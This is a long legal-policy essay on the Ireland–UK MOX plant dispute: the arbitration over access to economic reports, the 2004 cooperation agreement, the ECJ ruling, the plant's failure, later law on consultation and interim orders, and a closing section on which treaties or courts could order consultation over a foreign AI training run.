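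The arbitrators let Ireland's independent counsel read the full reports, including the secret passages, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague if they signed confidentiality undertakings. Counsel could take notes but not copies, and had to destroy the notes after the hearing. The arbitrators settled these rules within a week in October 2002. They did not let Ireland's expert witness, Gordon MacKerron, see the full reports, which limited what Ireland could do with the figures. Even so, ITLOS could have ordered something similar in 2001.

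Ireland won the first legal argument. Britain said that Article 9 only required it to have a domestic system for handling requests. Two of the three arbitrators, Gavan Griffith (Ireland's appointee) and Lord Mustill (Britain's), held that a state must actually disclose the information, and that an international tribunal can check whether it has. The chairman, Michael Reisman, disagreed. He pointed out that arbitration could not meet the two-month limit, and this case had indeed taken more than two years.

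But Mustill then joined Reisman to reject Ireland's claim. In their view Article 9 covered only information about the state of the sea and was not a general freedom of information law. They said none of the 14 categories could plausibly be described as information about the state of the sea. Ireland had argued that without the Arthur D. Little report there would have been no approval, and so no discharges. The majority answered that on this reasoning anything that helped an activity happen, however remotely, would count as information about it. They added that Ireland had not shown that the material concerned anything likely to harm the sea.

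Ireland had also relied on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose definition of environmental information includes economic analyses used in environmental decisions. The majority refused to apply it because neither country had ratified it. They did not decide whether disclosure would have damaged BNFL, because they found that the material was outside Article 9.

Griffith dissented. He said the majority had misread the list in Article 9, because the words "on the state of the maritime area" belong only to its first item. In his reading, information about a harmful activity is a separate item and need not describe the sea. He also stressed that Britain had commissioned the reports for the justification decision, so the economic figures were one side of the calculation used to permit the discharges. He would have treated both reports as covered by Article 9 and then held another hearing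 to decide which passages Britain could keep secret.

Griffith has the better reading of the text. The majority's worry about remote connections is reasonable, but the exceptions for confidentiality already protect most commercial information. He was less convincing when he said that the precautionary principle required Britain to prove the plant harmless. The OSPAR version requires "reasonable grounds for concern" and does not assign the burden of proof so explicitly. He hardly needed the argument, because if people must prove that an activity is likely to do harm before they can see information about it, they will often be denied the information they need to find out.

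Neither side of the panel considered the categories separately. The number of employees has very little to do with the Irish Sea, but the plant's throughput and lifespan help determine how much waste it will produce, and the number of shipments affects the risk of an accident at sea. A tribunal could have ordered Britain to disclose those figures, or at least to justify withholding them, without opening all of BNFL's accounts.

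Martiniussen (2003), writing for the environmental group Bellona, took the award to mean that Ireland could ask for environmental information about the plant but not for financial and commercial records. That was the result in practice, but it leaves open who decides which category a piece of information belongs to. Britain decided first, and Ireland needed two years of arbitration to have that decision reviewed, by which time the plant had been running for 18 months.

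The ITLOS order had the same problem. Ireland could still argue that the order covered throughput and shipment numbers, but only the arbitrators in the main case could settle that, and they had just declined to rule on what Britain should have disclosed. Ireland's list of June 2003 would have prevented much of the argument by naming the documents and figures in advance.

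## The 2004 agreement, the end of the lawsuit and the closure of the plant

After the arbitrators' recommendation of June 2003, the two governments negotiated confidentially for eighteen months. On 10 December 2004 the Irish environment minister, Dick Roche, and the British ambassador, Stewart Eldon, signed an agreement in Dublin and announced other measures.

The agreement requires both countries to notify each other quickly of a nuclear accident or incident of radiological significance, and to exchange information about how they operate and manage their nuclear facilities. Roche told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, that the model was a 1986 International Atomic Energy Agency convention on accidents that could send radioactivity across a border. Both countries already belonged to the convention, which allows members to add bilateral arrangements, according to *Presentation to PIME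 Conference* (2006), a set of slides from a nuclear conference in Vienna. The duty to share information about ordinary operation is closer to what ITLOS had ordered in 2001.

Britain also gave Ireland real-time access to RIMNET, its nationwide network of radiation monitors. Irish officials could see a rise in radiation in Britain without waiting for anyone to tell them. But the monitors measure radiation in the environment, so they detect a release only after it has happened.

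Staff of Ireland's Radiological Protection Institute visited Sellafield in September 2004. They looked at the authorisation of discharges into the Irish Sea and at the storage of highly radioactive liquid waste, which in 2001 had seemed the site's greatest danger to Ireland. The institute also took part in an exercise that simulated a major accident at the site.

Irish police had visited Sellafield in June at the invitation of the British nuclear police, who showed them the physical defences against a terrorist attack and briefed them on security. The Irish Times' *Gardai given security tour of Sellafield* reported that the British did not detail all the security measures and risks. Roche praised "an extraordinary degree of openness" and accepted that Britain could not share everything, because security was "a sovereign issue". Irish police could now check some of Britain's security assurances,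 whereas Ireland had been unable to check any in 2001. Their report stayed secret, so the Irish public had to trust the police.

The table compares the main items in Ireland's request of June 2003 with what it later received.

| What Ireland asked for | What it got |
|---|---|
| Monthly discharge figures, separately for the MOX plant and THORP | Updates on Sellafield's discharges, now every six months |
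| Monthly volumes in the liquid waste tanks | A visit that looked at how Britain stores this waste |
| Results of security reviews since 11 September 2001 | A police tour and briefing, with some details left out |
| Full details of every reportable accident | Early notification of accidents and incidents of radiological significance |
| Joint emergency planning | Cooperation on emergency planning and attendance at exercises |
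| No liquid discharges from the MOX plant and a cap on the rest | Nothing announced |
| Arrival times of ships and daily reports on their progress | Nothing announced |

Britain gave Ireland information and access, but it announced no new limit on how it would run the plants. Roche said at the signing that Ireland still wanted Sellafield closed, while Britain maintained that the site was safe.

### The Contact Group and its limits

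Much of the regular contact now takes place in the UK-Ireland Contact Group on Radiological Matters, which is older than the agreement. According to Hansard (2002), the group was already meeting every six months when officials gathered in London on 15 February 2002. Its members come from government departments, the nuclear and environmental regulators and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the British public body that owns Sellafield. The Isle of Man and Northern Ireland also send officials.

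The group was still active on 20 November 2025, when Ireland's energy department hosted a meeting. A month later, the British government published a communiqué, *UK-Ireland Contact Group on Radiological Matters, Winter 2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore get some account of these meetings, but they never got any account of the reports that the two governments sent ITLOS in December 2001.

Ireland can use the group to raise concerns about any British nuclear site. In 2018 its officials asked about mud dredged from the construction site of the Hinkley Point C power station, according to the Oireachtas (2018). The Welsh environmental regulator had already concluded that the mud was radiologically safe.

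The Contact Group faced a harder test in November 2019, when Sellafield's operator reported that an old waste silo was leaking radioactive water into the ground. Britain's Environment Agency then updated the group at its twice-yearly meetings. When newspapers wrote about the leak in December 2023, the Irish environment minister, Eamon Ryan, could tell the Oireachtas (2023) that his department had followed it for years and saw no significant new cause for concern.

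The same press reports alleged that hackers linked to Russia and China had broken into Sellafield's computers. The Irish Times' *Minister briefed by UK authorities about Sellafield leak and alleged cyberattack* (2023) reported that senior British officials briefed Ossian Smyth, a junior minister, within days of his request. In his answer, Ryan credited the Contact Group with regular reports on the leak, but not on the alleged hacking. This fits the pattern of 2004, when Britain was more open about radiation than about security.

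Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which now does the Radiological Protection Institute's work, deals with the British regulators rather than the company that runs Sellafield. On its page *About Sellafield*, the EPA puts the leak at about two cubic metres a day in March 2025, expects it to continue until the late 2050s, and considers the risk to Ireland negligible. In 2016 it also published a study of severe accidents at Sellafield, including terrorist attacks. The study found that even the worst cases would not require people in Ireland to shelter or evacuate, though they might require restrictions on food and farming. The judges had no independent estimate of this kind in 2001. However, the study covers the whole site, and ITLOS needed an estimate of the extra risk from one plant.

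Irish officials visited Sellafield again in July 2022 and July 2023. Their minister told the Oireachtas that the Contact Group gave Ireland "unprecedented access to documentation, personnel and reports". But the regulators can still withhold a great deal. In July 2021 the EPA and its British counterpart, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, signed an *Arrangement for the Exchange of Information and Co-operation in the Safety Regulation*. It covers incident reports, inspections and safety assessments, but also lists 21 categories of information that the regulators "do not intend to exchange". These include anything that might harm the commercial interests of "any person", as well as categories covering national security, economic interests and the development of government policy.

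Under those exceptions, a British regulator could again refuse to disclose the MOX plant's throughput or the number of plutonium shipments. The arrangement was to run until July 2026 unless the regulators extended it, and either regulator could end it with thirty days' notice.

### How the case ended without a ruling

When the arbitrators suspended the proceedings in June 2003, they expected this to give the European Community time to clarify who could hear the dispute (McDorman, *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, 2004). In October the European Commission decided to take Ireland to court. Ireland asked the arbitrators to wait for the outcome, and they agreed in *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 4* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2003). They kept the ITLOS measure and Britain's recent assurances in place, and told both governments to report on compliance every six months from May 2004.

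The Commission argued that Ireland had broken European law by taking Britain to arbitration. Britain supported the Commission, and Sweden supported Ireland. On 30 May 2006, in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland*, case C-459/03, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland.

The court noted that the European Community had joined UNCLOS alongside its members, and that European rules already covered most of the matters in the articles Ireland relied on. Those articles were therefore part of European law. Under article 292 of the EC treaty, member states had promised to settle disputes about European law only through the treaty's own procedures. Ireland had also broken this promise by asking the arbitrators to take several European directives into account.

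The court also ruled against Ireland for starting the arbitration without first informing and consulting the European institutions. Ireland had itself sued Britain for failing to consult.

Article 282 of UNCLOS, which gives priority to other binding procedures, supported the court's conclusion. Britain had cited that article to ITLOS in 2001 without success. ITLOS had looked at jurisdiction only provisionally, but the court's ruling supported the concerns that judges Nelson, Jesus and Anderson had expressed about the tribunal's reasoning, at least for disputes between EU members.

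The European Court did not decide whether the plant violated UNCLOS. Ireland could have brought that question to it under article 227 of the EC treaty, but by then the plant had been operating for more than four years. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 5*, the arbitrators told both governments in January 2007 that they could stop reporting, and formalised this decision the next month. Ireland withdrew its claim on 15 February. The two governments exchanged letters about costs between July 2007 and January 2008. The arbitrators closed the case on 6 June 2008 in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 6* (2008), leaving each side to pay its own costs and half of the tribunal's.

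Mensah and Wolfrum had accepted the start-up in 2001 partly because Britain would bear the risk of losing the case later. That risk never materialized, for reasons unrelated to the plant. The duty to consult that ITLOS had imposed applied only until the arbitrators' decision, so it presumably lapsed when the case closed, after six and a half years.

### What brought the new access about

Irish ministers credited the legal proceedings. Roche called the access "a substantial advance on the situation that applied prior to the discussions". In 2008 his successor told the Oireachtas that all the new measures came from a review the arbitrators had "ordered", although they had only recommended it. Both ministers had an obvious reason to find some benefit in the litigation, since Ireland had lost the OSPAR case and got no ruling in this one.

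The 2001 order had at least one quick effect. On 11 December, eight days after the judges issued it, officials from both countries and Ireland's radiation experts met in Dublin to discuss compliance, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Sellafield*. But the first new access to Sellafield, the police visit, came two and a half years later. In the meantime, the arbitrators found that cooperation was not always timely or effective. Because the order was already in place, they could supervise it through the six-monthly reports, though they could also have prescribed a measure of their own.

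The agreement's timing fits the 2003 recommendation much better. At the signing, the British ambassador said the results went "beyond what either party envisaged" when the talks began eighteen months earlier. The talks therefore began in June 2003, the month of the recommendation. The agreement's content also fits, since the arbitrators had asked for a review of the channels between the governments and for secure arrangements to coordinate them.

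However, Britain had already offered such a review that April, in its written defence against the charge that it was not cooperating. So the lawsuit probably produced the offer, and the arbitrators turned it into a recommendation. The suit also kept up some pressure after November 2003. No judgment was in sight, but each government had to report on its conduct twice a year to the arbitrators who might eventually judge it. Roche told the Oireachtas in January 2005 that both had sent their latest reports on 30 November, ten days before they signed the agreement.

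Ordinary diplomacy would probably have produced some of the results anyway. The Contact Group already existed, and the two governments had a draft agreement on early notification before the hearing of June 2003. The British and Irish nuclear regulators had exchanged information since 1980 and renewed their arrangement in May 2003, a month before the recommendation. But diplomacy was slow. Officials discussed a draft paper on Sellafield by Ireland and the Isle of Man in February 2002. Eleven months later the British-Irish Council, a forum for the governments of the two islands, had a revised draft before it, according to the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Safety* (2003).

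The notification agreement and the regulators' exchanges would therefore probably have happened eventually without a court case. The visits by police and radiation experts probably owe much more to the lawsuit and the 2003 recommendation. On this evidence the 2001 order contributed least, although it may have made it harder for Britain to refuse to talk. Norway would be a useful comparison because it also objected to Sellafield but did not sue. If Britain gave Norwegian experts similar access in those years, the litigation mattered less than Irish ministers thought.

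Britain has also continued to provide the access for many years since the lawsuit ended, so it must have had other reasons. One may be that visits and meetings cost far less than changing how Sellafield operates.

### A plant that hardly worked

The MOX plant was a commercial disaster. The table uses figures from *Sellafield MOX Plant – Lessons Learned Review* (2012), a draft that the British energy department released after a freedom of information request.

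| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output | 120 tonnes | 4.8 tonnes in the best year |
| Capital cost up to early 2002 | £280 million, approved in 1993 | £484 million |
| Overall value | £400 million gain | About £2.2 billion loss, including future clean-up |

The plant made 13.8 tonnes of fuel in its lifetime, about six weeks' output at the planned rate. It produced none in its first two financial years. By spring 2009 it had made 6.3 tonnes and had a negative cash flow of £626 million, according to a ministerial answer in the Acronym Institute's *Proliferation in Parliament* (2009).

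BNFL had planned to buy the German company Siemens's MOX business and use its expertise. The purchase fell through, but BNFL went ahead with the plant, relying on its own limited experience. The review concluded that the plant was "not fit for purpose" and that for much of its life there was "an unwillingness to face up to the scale of the problems". Making MOX fuel was feasible. France's Melox plant had produced about 1,500 tonnes since 1995, according to Scientific American's *Plutonium Fuel Supplier Shuts Down in Wake of Fukushima Disaster*.

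In 2010 the NDA, which had taken over the plant, agreed with ten Japanese electricity companies on a plan to improve the plant and make fuel for them. One of them was TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi power station. After the earthquake and nuclear accident of March 2011, the companies' orders became very uncertain. On 3 August the NDA (2011) announced that it would close the plant "at the earliest practical opportunity" to protect British taxpayers from further losses. The NDA described the closure as a commercial decision and did not mention Ireland or the discharges.

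Ireland was right to doubt the economic case. In 2001 the government's consultants estimated that going ahead was worth £216 million, excluding the money already spent on construction. Even without the £484 million of early capital costs, the plant lost roughly £1.7 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the consultants discounted future cash flows and the 2012 review did not. The review also noted that Britain would have had to pay to deal with the plutonium some other way. The plant's failure undermines the 2001 finding that its benefits outweighed its detriments. Releasing the full reports to Ireland might not have prevented the mistake, since the consultants had more complete figures and still recommended going ahead. Even after the plant closed, the government withheld parts of the review as commercially confidential.

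The main official finding on the MOX plant's own discharges is still the European Commission's favourable opinion of 1997, a forecast based on British information. The EPA's measurements cover Sellafield as a whole and cannot isolate the MOX plant. The EPA reports that artificial radioactivity from all sources accounts for less than 1 per cent of the average radiation dose in Ireland. The plant's predicted discharges were tiny and it ran at a small fraction of its capacity, so it is very unlikely to have made a measurable difference.

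This does not show that ITLOS was right to let the plant start. The judges had to assume that it would work. Its breakdowns probably meant fewer shipments and less plutonium in process than either government expected, but that was luck. Nine years without a serious accident are also weak evidence about rare accidents. If the chance of a serious accident had been 1 in 1,000 each year, the plant would still have had a 99 per cent chance of getting through nine years safely. The better argument for the refusal is that the predicted doses were very low even at full output, and the judges had that evidence in 2001.

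The plant's failure weakens Britain's argument about the cost of waiting. In 2002–03, its first full financial year after the start-up, the plant produced no fuel and cost about £1.5 million a week, roughly four times Britain's estimate of the cost of keeping it idle. A six-month pause would have done little harm to customers who waited until at least 2004 anyway, though the judges could not have known this.

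Britain had also said that BNFL would pay if the start-up had to be undone. The 2012 review estimated that cleaning out and decommissioning the plant would cost £800 million. By then the plant belonged to the publicly funded NDA.

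## What international law now requires of states that must consult

The 2001 order told Britain and Ireland to cooperate but did not say what good cooperation consists of. Other texts and later rulings have filled much of that gap. One of those texts already existed when ITLOS issued the order.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law, finished 19 articles on preventing cross-border harm in August 2001, less than four months before the MOX order. ITLOS did not mention them. The General Assembly only took note of the articles, as the Commission's rapporteur, Pemmaraju (2023), recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. They had not led to a treaty by July 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous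 activities*. Because the articles are not a treaty, they bind a state only where they restate duties it already has.

The articles apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". They cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of significant harm, so Ireland's fears about accidents and attacks would have been relevant. The table gives the main rules, from the text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The host is the state where the activity takes place.

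| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 7 | The host must base any decision to authorise the activity on an assessment of the possible cross-border harm. |
| 8 | If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the host must notify the neighbour and send the technical information. It must not decide on authorisation until the neighbour replies, for up to six months. |
| 9 | If either state asks, both must consult and agree at the start on a reasonable time frame. If the talks fail, the host may go ahead but must take the neighbour's interests into account. |
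| 11 | A neighbour that has received no notification may ask for it, giving documented grounds. A host that refuses must give documented reasons and, if asked, consult. During these talks it must, on request, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity "for a reasonable period". |
| 12 | While the activity continues, both states must promptly exchange all available information relevant to preventing harm. |
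| 14 | The host may withhold information vital to national security or industrial secrets, or concerning intellectual property, but must in good faith provide as much as possible. |
| 19 | If the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either may demand an impartial fact-finding commission. |

Article 8 would not have helped Ireland much, because it depends on the host's own assessment, and Britain's had found no significant risk. Article 11 fits the MOX dispute better. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) explains that a neighbour can make the host take a "second look" even if the host has concluded in good faith that there is no risk. The neighbour needs more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", since the host may have to suspend its plans. Ireland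 could document gaps in the 1993 environmental statement but had no dose estimate of its own, so Britain could have disputed whether Ireland met this standard. If Ireland did meet it, the result might have been a pause of up to six months, like the one its lawyer suggested to ITLOS.

The articles also leave a gap. The host's duty to wait under article 8 ends when the neighbour replies, and the power to suspend appears only in article 11. Article 9 does not expressly stop a host that did notify its neighbour from authorising the project during the talks, although it seems to assume that the decision comes afterwards.

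The commentary says that consultation must be more than a formality but does not give the other state a veto. It cites a 1969 judgment, which held that negotiations are not meaningful if either side insists on its own position without considering any change. Both governments came close to this in October 2001, when neither would change its position on suspending the authorisation.

Article 10 lists factors for the two states to weigh, including how much each is willing to contribute to the cost of prevention. The operator or the host normally pays, but a neighbour that offers money can reasonably expect costlier precautions. By this standard, Britain's complaint that Ireland had not offered to pay for the delay was fair. The seven weeks would have cost £2.7 million, which a government that thought the risk was serious could have afforded.

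The rule on secrets is more useful to a neighbour than it looks. The commentary calls it a "narrow exception" and says that a host must still try to provide information, including a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of possible harm. Ireland could have used this to ask for accident estimates. It would have had more trouble getting the plant's throughput and the number of shipments, which Britain could have called industrial secrets. Article 14 relies on the host's good faith, so nobody checks such a claim. A fact-finding commission might look into it, but the states could take nine months just to appoint one, and its recommendations would not bind them.

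### May a state build while it is consulting?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) answered this question in a dispute over two pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a state planning such works had to inform a joint river commission. If the works might significantly damage the other state, the planning state had to notify it, and the other state had 180 days to respond. If it objected, the two had another 180 days to negotiate. Uruguay authorised one mill in October 2003 and the other in February 2005, and sent Argentina the environmental assessments only afterwards.

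The ICJ (2010) held that notification must come before the host decides whether the project is environmentally acceptable, because the neighbour is entitled to help ensure that the assessment is complete. Uruguay argued that the companies had themselves told the commission about the mills. The judges answered that information from companies does not fulfil the state's own duty to inform.

The judges then held that Uruguay could not authorise or build the mills while the procedure was under way. Otherwise, they said, the negotiations "would no longer have any purpose". Uruguay had described the foundations as preparatory work, but the judges treated them as part of the construction.

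This obligation ended when the negotiations failed, on 3 February 2006. Argentina wanted it to last until the court ruled on the dispute, but the judges found no such rule in the treaty. They also said that the treaty did not make them the final authority on whether a project could go ahead. From that date Uruguay could build "at its own risk", so Argentina's right to be consulted allowed it to delay the project but not to veto it.

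ITLOS did the opposite in 2001, when it ordered talks and let the plant start during them. By the ICJ's reasoning, those talks lost much of their purpose once the plant started on 20 December. A state in Ireland's position would now have a much better argument for a short pause, but the argument could still fail, because the ICJ was applying a detailed treaty that only Argentina and Uruguay had signed. The court did say that this treaty was "perfectly in keeping with" international law on the subject. Uruguay accepted that general international law forbids a state from carrying out a project during negotiations, and disputed only whether this covered preparatory work. In a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the ICJ said that general international law requires notification and consultation if an environmental assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm,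 but it did not add a waiting period.

The ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive duties to protect the river, according to the court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). By then the second mill, one of the largest in the world, had been running since November 2007 (Payne, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, 2010). The court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it and held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy.

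This weakens Mensah's argument that the arbitrators could remedy any breach of Ireland's procedural rights by closing the plant or requiring the missed steps. When the ICJ had a similar choice, it did neither. A state that can expect only a declaration once the project is finished will get little from its right to be consulted unless it protects that right earlier. The ICJ took a different view in July 2006, when it refused Argentina's request to suspend construction, reasoning that building the mills would not create a fait accompli.

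Argentina also lost on the burden of proof, where it made the same argument Ireland had made to ITLOS. The ICJ accepted that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty, but not that it required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless. It added that a state should cooperate in providing evidence it holds, even if the other side has to prove the case. This would have helped Ireland somewhat, since Britain held nearly all the evidence about the plant's first weeks.

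### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

Two advisory opinions on climate change have given the MOX order more authority than it had in 2001. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but governments and courts treat them as strong evidence of the law.

In May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states, ITLOS (2024) set out what UNCLOS requires of states whose greenhouse gases harm the sea. It quoted its statement in the MOX order that the duty to cooperate is a "fundamental principle", and added that the duty "permeates the entirety of Part XII" of UNCLOS.

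The opinion also partly settles the argument about article 197, which Britain said it had met by joining the OSPAR Convention. ITLOS agreed with Britain that the article is about rules and standards, but said that the duty is continuous, so adopting a treaty does not discharge it. States must take part in good faith and make a "substantial effort". Judges assess the effort but may also look at the results, so a government that attends every meeting and never changes anything could have to justify its conduct.

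Much of the opinion is about due diligence, which means that a state must do its best to prevent harm but need not guarantee success. The state needs laws, procedures and enforcement, and it must monitor private companies. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. Due diligence includes precaution, so a state that disregards a risk fails in its duty even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. ITLOS had avoided the subject of precaution in 2001. Under its new position, Britain could not have dismissed a risk merely because Ireland could not prove it, but a host does not have to prove its project safe.

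Two of the findings on environmental assessment would also have helped Ireland. ITLOS said that whether article 206 requires an assessment is an objective question of fact and science, and that precaution may narrow the state's discretion. It also said that an assessment may cover the combined effects of the planned activity and other activities. Ireland could have cited this to argue that the MOX plant's assessment should include THORP's discharges, although for most kinds of pollution the opinion permits but does not require an assessment of combined effects.

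The ICJ followed in July 2025, holding that the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. It cited the MOX order among its authorities. ITLOS had barely explained its sentence on the duty in 2001, but that sentence now supports a rule that applies well beyond the sea. The opinion lists what due diligence involves, including precautionary measures where necessary, risk assessments, and notifying and consulting other states "as appropriate". In *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, the legal scholar Caroline Foster calls the recognition of this customary duty for climate change a "breakthrough moment" and points out that the court requires "sustained and continuous" cooperation.

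This advance helps less when a state wants particular documents by a particular date, because the court said that states may choose how they cooperate, as long as they act in good faith and with due diligence. Both courts set a stringent standard of diligence for greenhouse gases because the science is so well established. The ICJ called that risk "indisputably established", whereas the risk from the MOX plant was disputed. A government objecting to a project whose dangers are disputed can rely on the duties to assess, notify and consult, but the same strict standard may not apply.

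### More specific interim orders, and a new test

Judges have also begun to write more specific orders. In the land reclamation case, ITLOS (2003) told Malaysia and Singapore to set up a group of independent experts, who had at most a year to determine the effects of Singapore's works and propose remedies (*Land Reclamation dispute between Malaysia and Singapore*, 2003). The two governments settled in 2005, after the experts had reported. In 2011 the ICJ let Costa Rica send environmental staff into a wetland that Nicaragua also claimed, but only after consulting the secretariat of the international wetlands convention and notifying Nicaragua. In 2015 an ITLOS chamber prohibited new oil drilling by Ghana in waters that Côte d'Ivoire claimed, but let existing drilling continue if Ghana monitored it strictly. Of these measures, the group of experts would have been the most useful in the MOX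 case, because the two governments disagreed about the science. The Ghana order shows that judges can stop the next step of a project without stopping all of it.

Interim orders have become a little harder to get since 2001, when ITLOS did not ask whether Ireland's claimed rights were likely to exist. In the pulp mills case in 2006, ICJ judge Ronny Abraham argued that a court should not restrain a state without considering that question. The ICJ adopted the idea in 2009, in Belgium's case to make Senegal prosecute or extradite the former president of Chad. Since then the applicant has had to show that the rights it claims are "at least plausible" and that the measures it requests would protect those rights. ITLOS adopted the plausibility test in 2015. It now also requires a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to the rights in dispute, much as Britain had argued in 2001.

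Under the plausibility test, a state does not have to prove the right it claims. Ireland's claim to information and a proper assessment would almost certainly have passed, given the wording of articles 123 and 206. Its claim that any new radioactive discharge was unlawful would have been more doubtful, given how UNCLOS defines pollution. Procedural rights are usually easier to show to be plausible than a claim of future harm, so the test favours consultation orders over suspensions. It could also support a short pause if the right at stake is to have an assessment before the project starts.

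The test can extend to the facts. In 2017 the ICJ refused Ukraine's request for measures under a treaty against financing terrorism because Ukraine had not produced enough evidence that whoever provided the funds had the intention or knowledge the treaty requires. This could be a serious obstacle for a state whose neighbour holds the evidence, so such a state has good reason to ask for information first.

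### Fukushima

Japan's release of treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a hard case for these rules. The water had filled more than a thousand tanks since the 2011 accident. Treatment removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to dilute the water and discharge it into the Pacific over about thirty years.

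China and several Pacific island states objected. South Korea's president told officials to look into asking ITLOS for provisional measures, but South Korea did not sue. The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the plan at Japan's request and found in July 2023 that it met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. The release began on 24 August, and China banned Japanese seafood the same day.

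Japan did better than Britain had in several ways. Other countries had more than two years' notice, the operator published its assessment, an international agency checked it, and South Korean experts inspected the site three months before the release. But the government announced its decision in April 2021, and the operator did not publish its assessment of the radiological effects until that November. Under the Pulp Mills judgment, a neighbour should see the assessment before the host decides. Japan could answer that its nuclear regulator did not approve the plan until July 2022.

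Japan's more basic answer is that the duty to notify and consult depends on a risk of significant harm, and both the operator and the agency predicted doses far too small for that. Ireland had the same difficulty. A neighbour that distrusts the host's assessment most wants to check it, but has little legal right to do so if the assessment predicts little harm. An independent review helps, although China did not accept the agency's.

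In September 2024, thirteen months after the release began, Japan and China announced that China and other countries would join wider monitoring under the agency and take their own samples. China said it would gradually resume seafood imports. Unlike the Pacific islands, China had a large market to bargain with. A consultation order could have given every objecting state in the case the same access before the first discharge.

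Monitoring is useful in this case because the operator releases the water in batches and can hold back the next one if a sample is bad. When the danger comes from a single irreversible step, samples taken afterwards are much less useful, and the neighbour needs information and a pause before that step.

### What a well-drafted order would contain

Most of the elements below have a precedent in the texts and cases above or in the MOX litigation itself. The main exception is the rule on costs at the end, which no court appears to have tried. An order would contain:

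1. A date for the first meeting and a date on which the talks end, unless both governments agree to extend them.
2. A pause until that end date on the step that would be hardest to undo, including any preparatory work that forms part of it. If the judges refuse a pause, the host should at least have to give several weeks' written notice of the step.
3. A list of the documents and figures each side must hand over, with delivery dates, like the list Ireland drew up in June 2003.
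4. A procedure for secrets. Independent lawyers and experts read the withheld material under confidentiality undertakings, as Ireland's counsel did in the OSPAR case, and the neighbour's government receives at least a description of the risk and the possible harm.
5. A group of independent experts whom both governments accept, with a deadline for their study and an interim report before the paused step.
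6. An assessment that covers connected activities as well as the disputed project.
7. A duty on the host to answer the neighbour's proposals in writing and give reasons for rejecting them.
8. Monitoring for as long as the activity continues, with data or samples that the neighbour can test for itself, and immediate notice of emergencies.
9. Regular reports on compliance to the other government and to the judges who will decide the case, with a version for the public.
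10. Rules for what happens if the talks fail. Either government can return to the judges at short notice. The host may then proceed at its own risk, but it may not later use money it spent after the order as an argument for keeping the project.

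## Who could order consultation over an AI training run, and what outsiders can already see

Ireland could take Britain to ITLOS without Britain's consent to that particular case, because both had joined UNCLOS and its system of compulsory dispute settlement. A government that objects to a foreign training run, the computation that produces an AI model, has no such treaty to rely on. A frontier run uses a large data centre for weeks or months. ITLOS decided Ireland's request in 24 days, so a court that worked as fast could often act before a run ended, but the government would have to find one with jurisdiction.

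### Treaties and courts

The treaty closest to the subject is the framework convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in Vilnius. Under article 29, parties must try to settle disputes through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", which can include the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of member governments. A government can therefore refuse arbitration without breaking any rule, and no court can make interim orders while the two sides negotiate.

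The convention also leaves out most of what an objecting state would complain about. National defence is outside its scope, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run is such development, so the objecting state would have to rely on the testing exception. Each government can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

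Despite the research exemption, Article 25(2) still requires the parties to exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. But they need to do so only "as appropriate", and the article sets no deadline, unlike the OSPAR Convention.

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute about any question of international law, but only if both states have consented. They can consent for a single case, in a treaty, or in a standing declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in advance. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ended its declaration in 1986 after Nicaragua sued it. China has none. Britain, Canada and Japan have declarations with various exceptions, so a run in Britain would be easier to litigate than one in California. The court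 must also find that it has jurisdiction prima facie before it can order interim measures, so a request for them doesn't avoid the need for consent.

Treaties on other subjects sometimes contain a clause that sends disputes to the court. Iran used a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce to sue the United States over sanctions, and won provisional measures in October 2018. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. Such treaties cover trade and the treatment of foreign nationals, which a training run abroad would rarely affect. UNCLOS is no better a basis for a case, because the United States never joined it and the objecting state would have to show a danger to the sea.

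The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention comes closer in one respect, because the United States, China and Britain all belong to it and its article V obliges them to consult one another about problems in applying it. A government that feared a model would help people make a pathogen might invoke this article, although the treaty predates modern AI and has no tribunal. Russia called a meeting under article V in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but the parties failed to agree on a conclusion.

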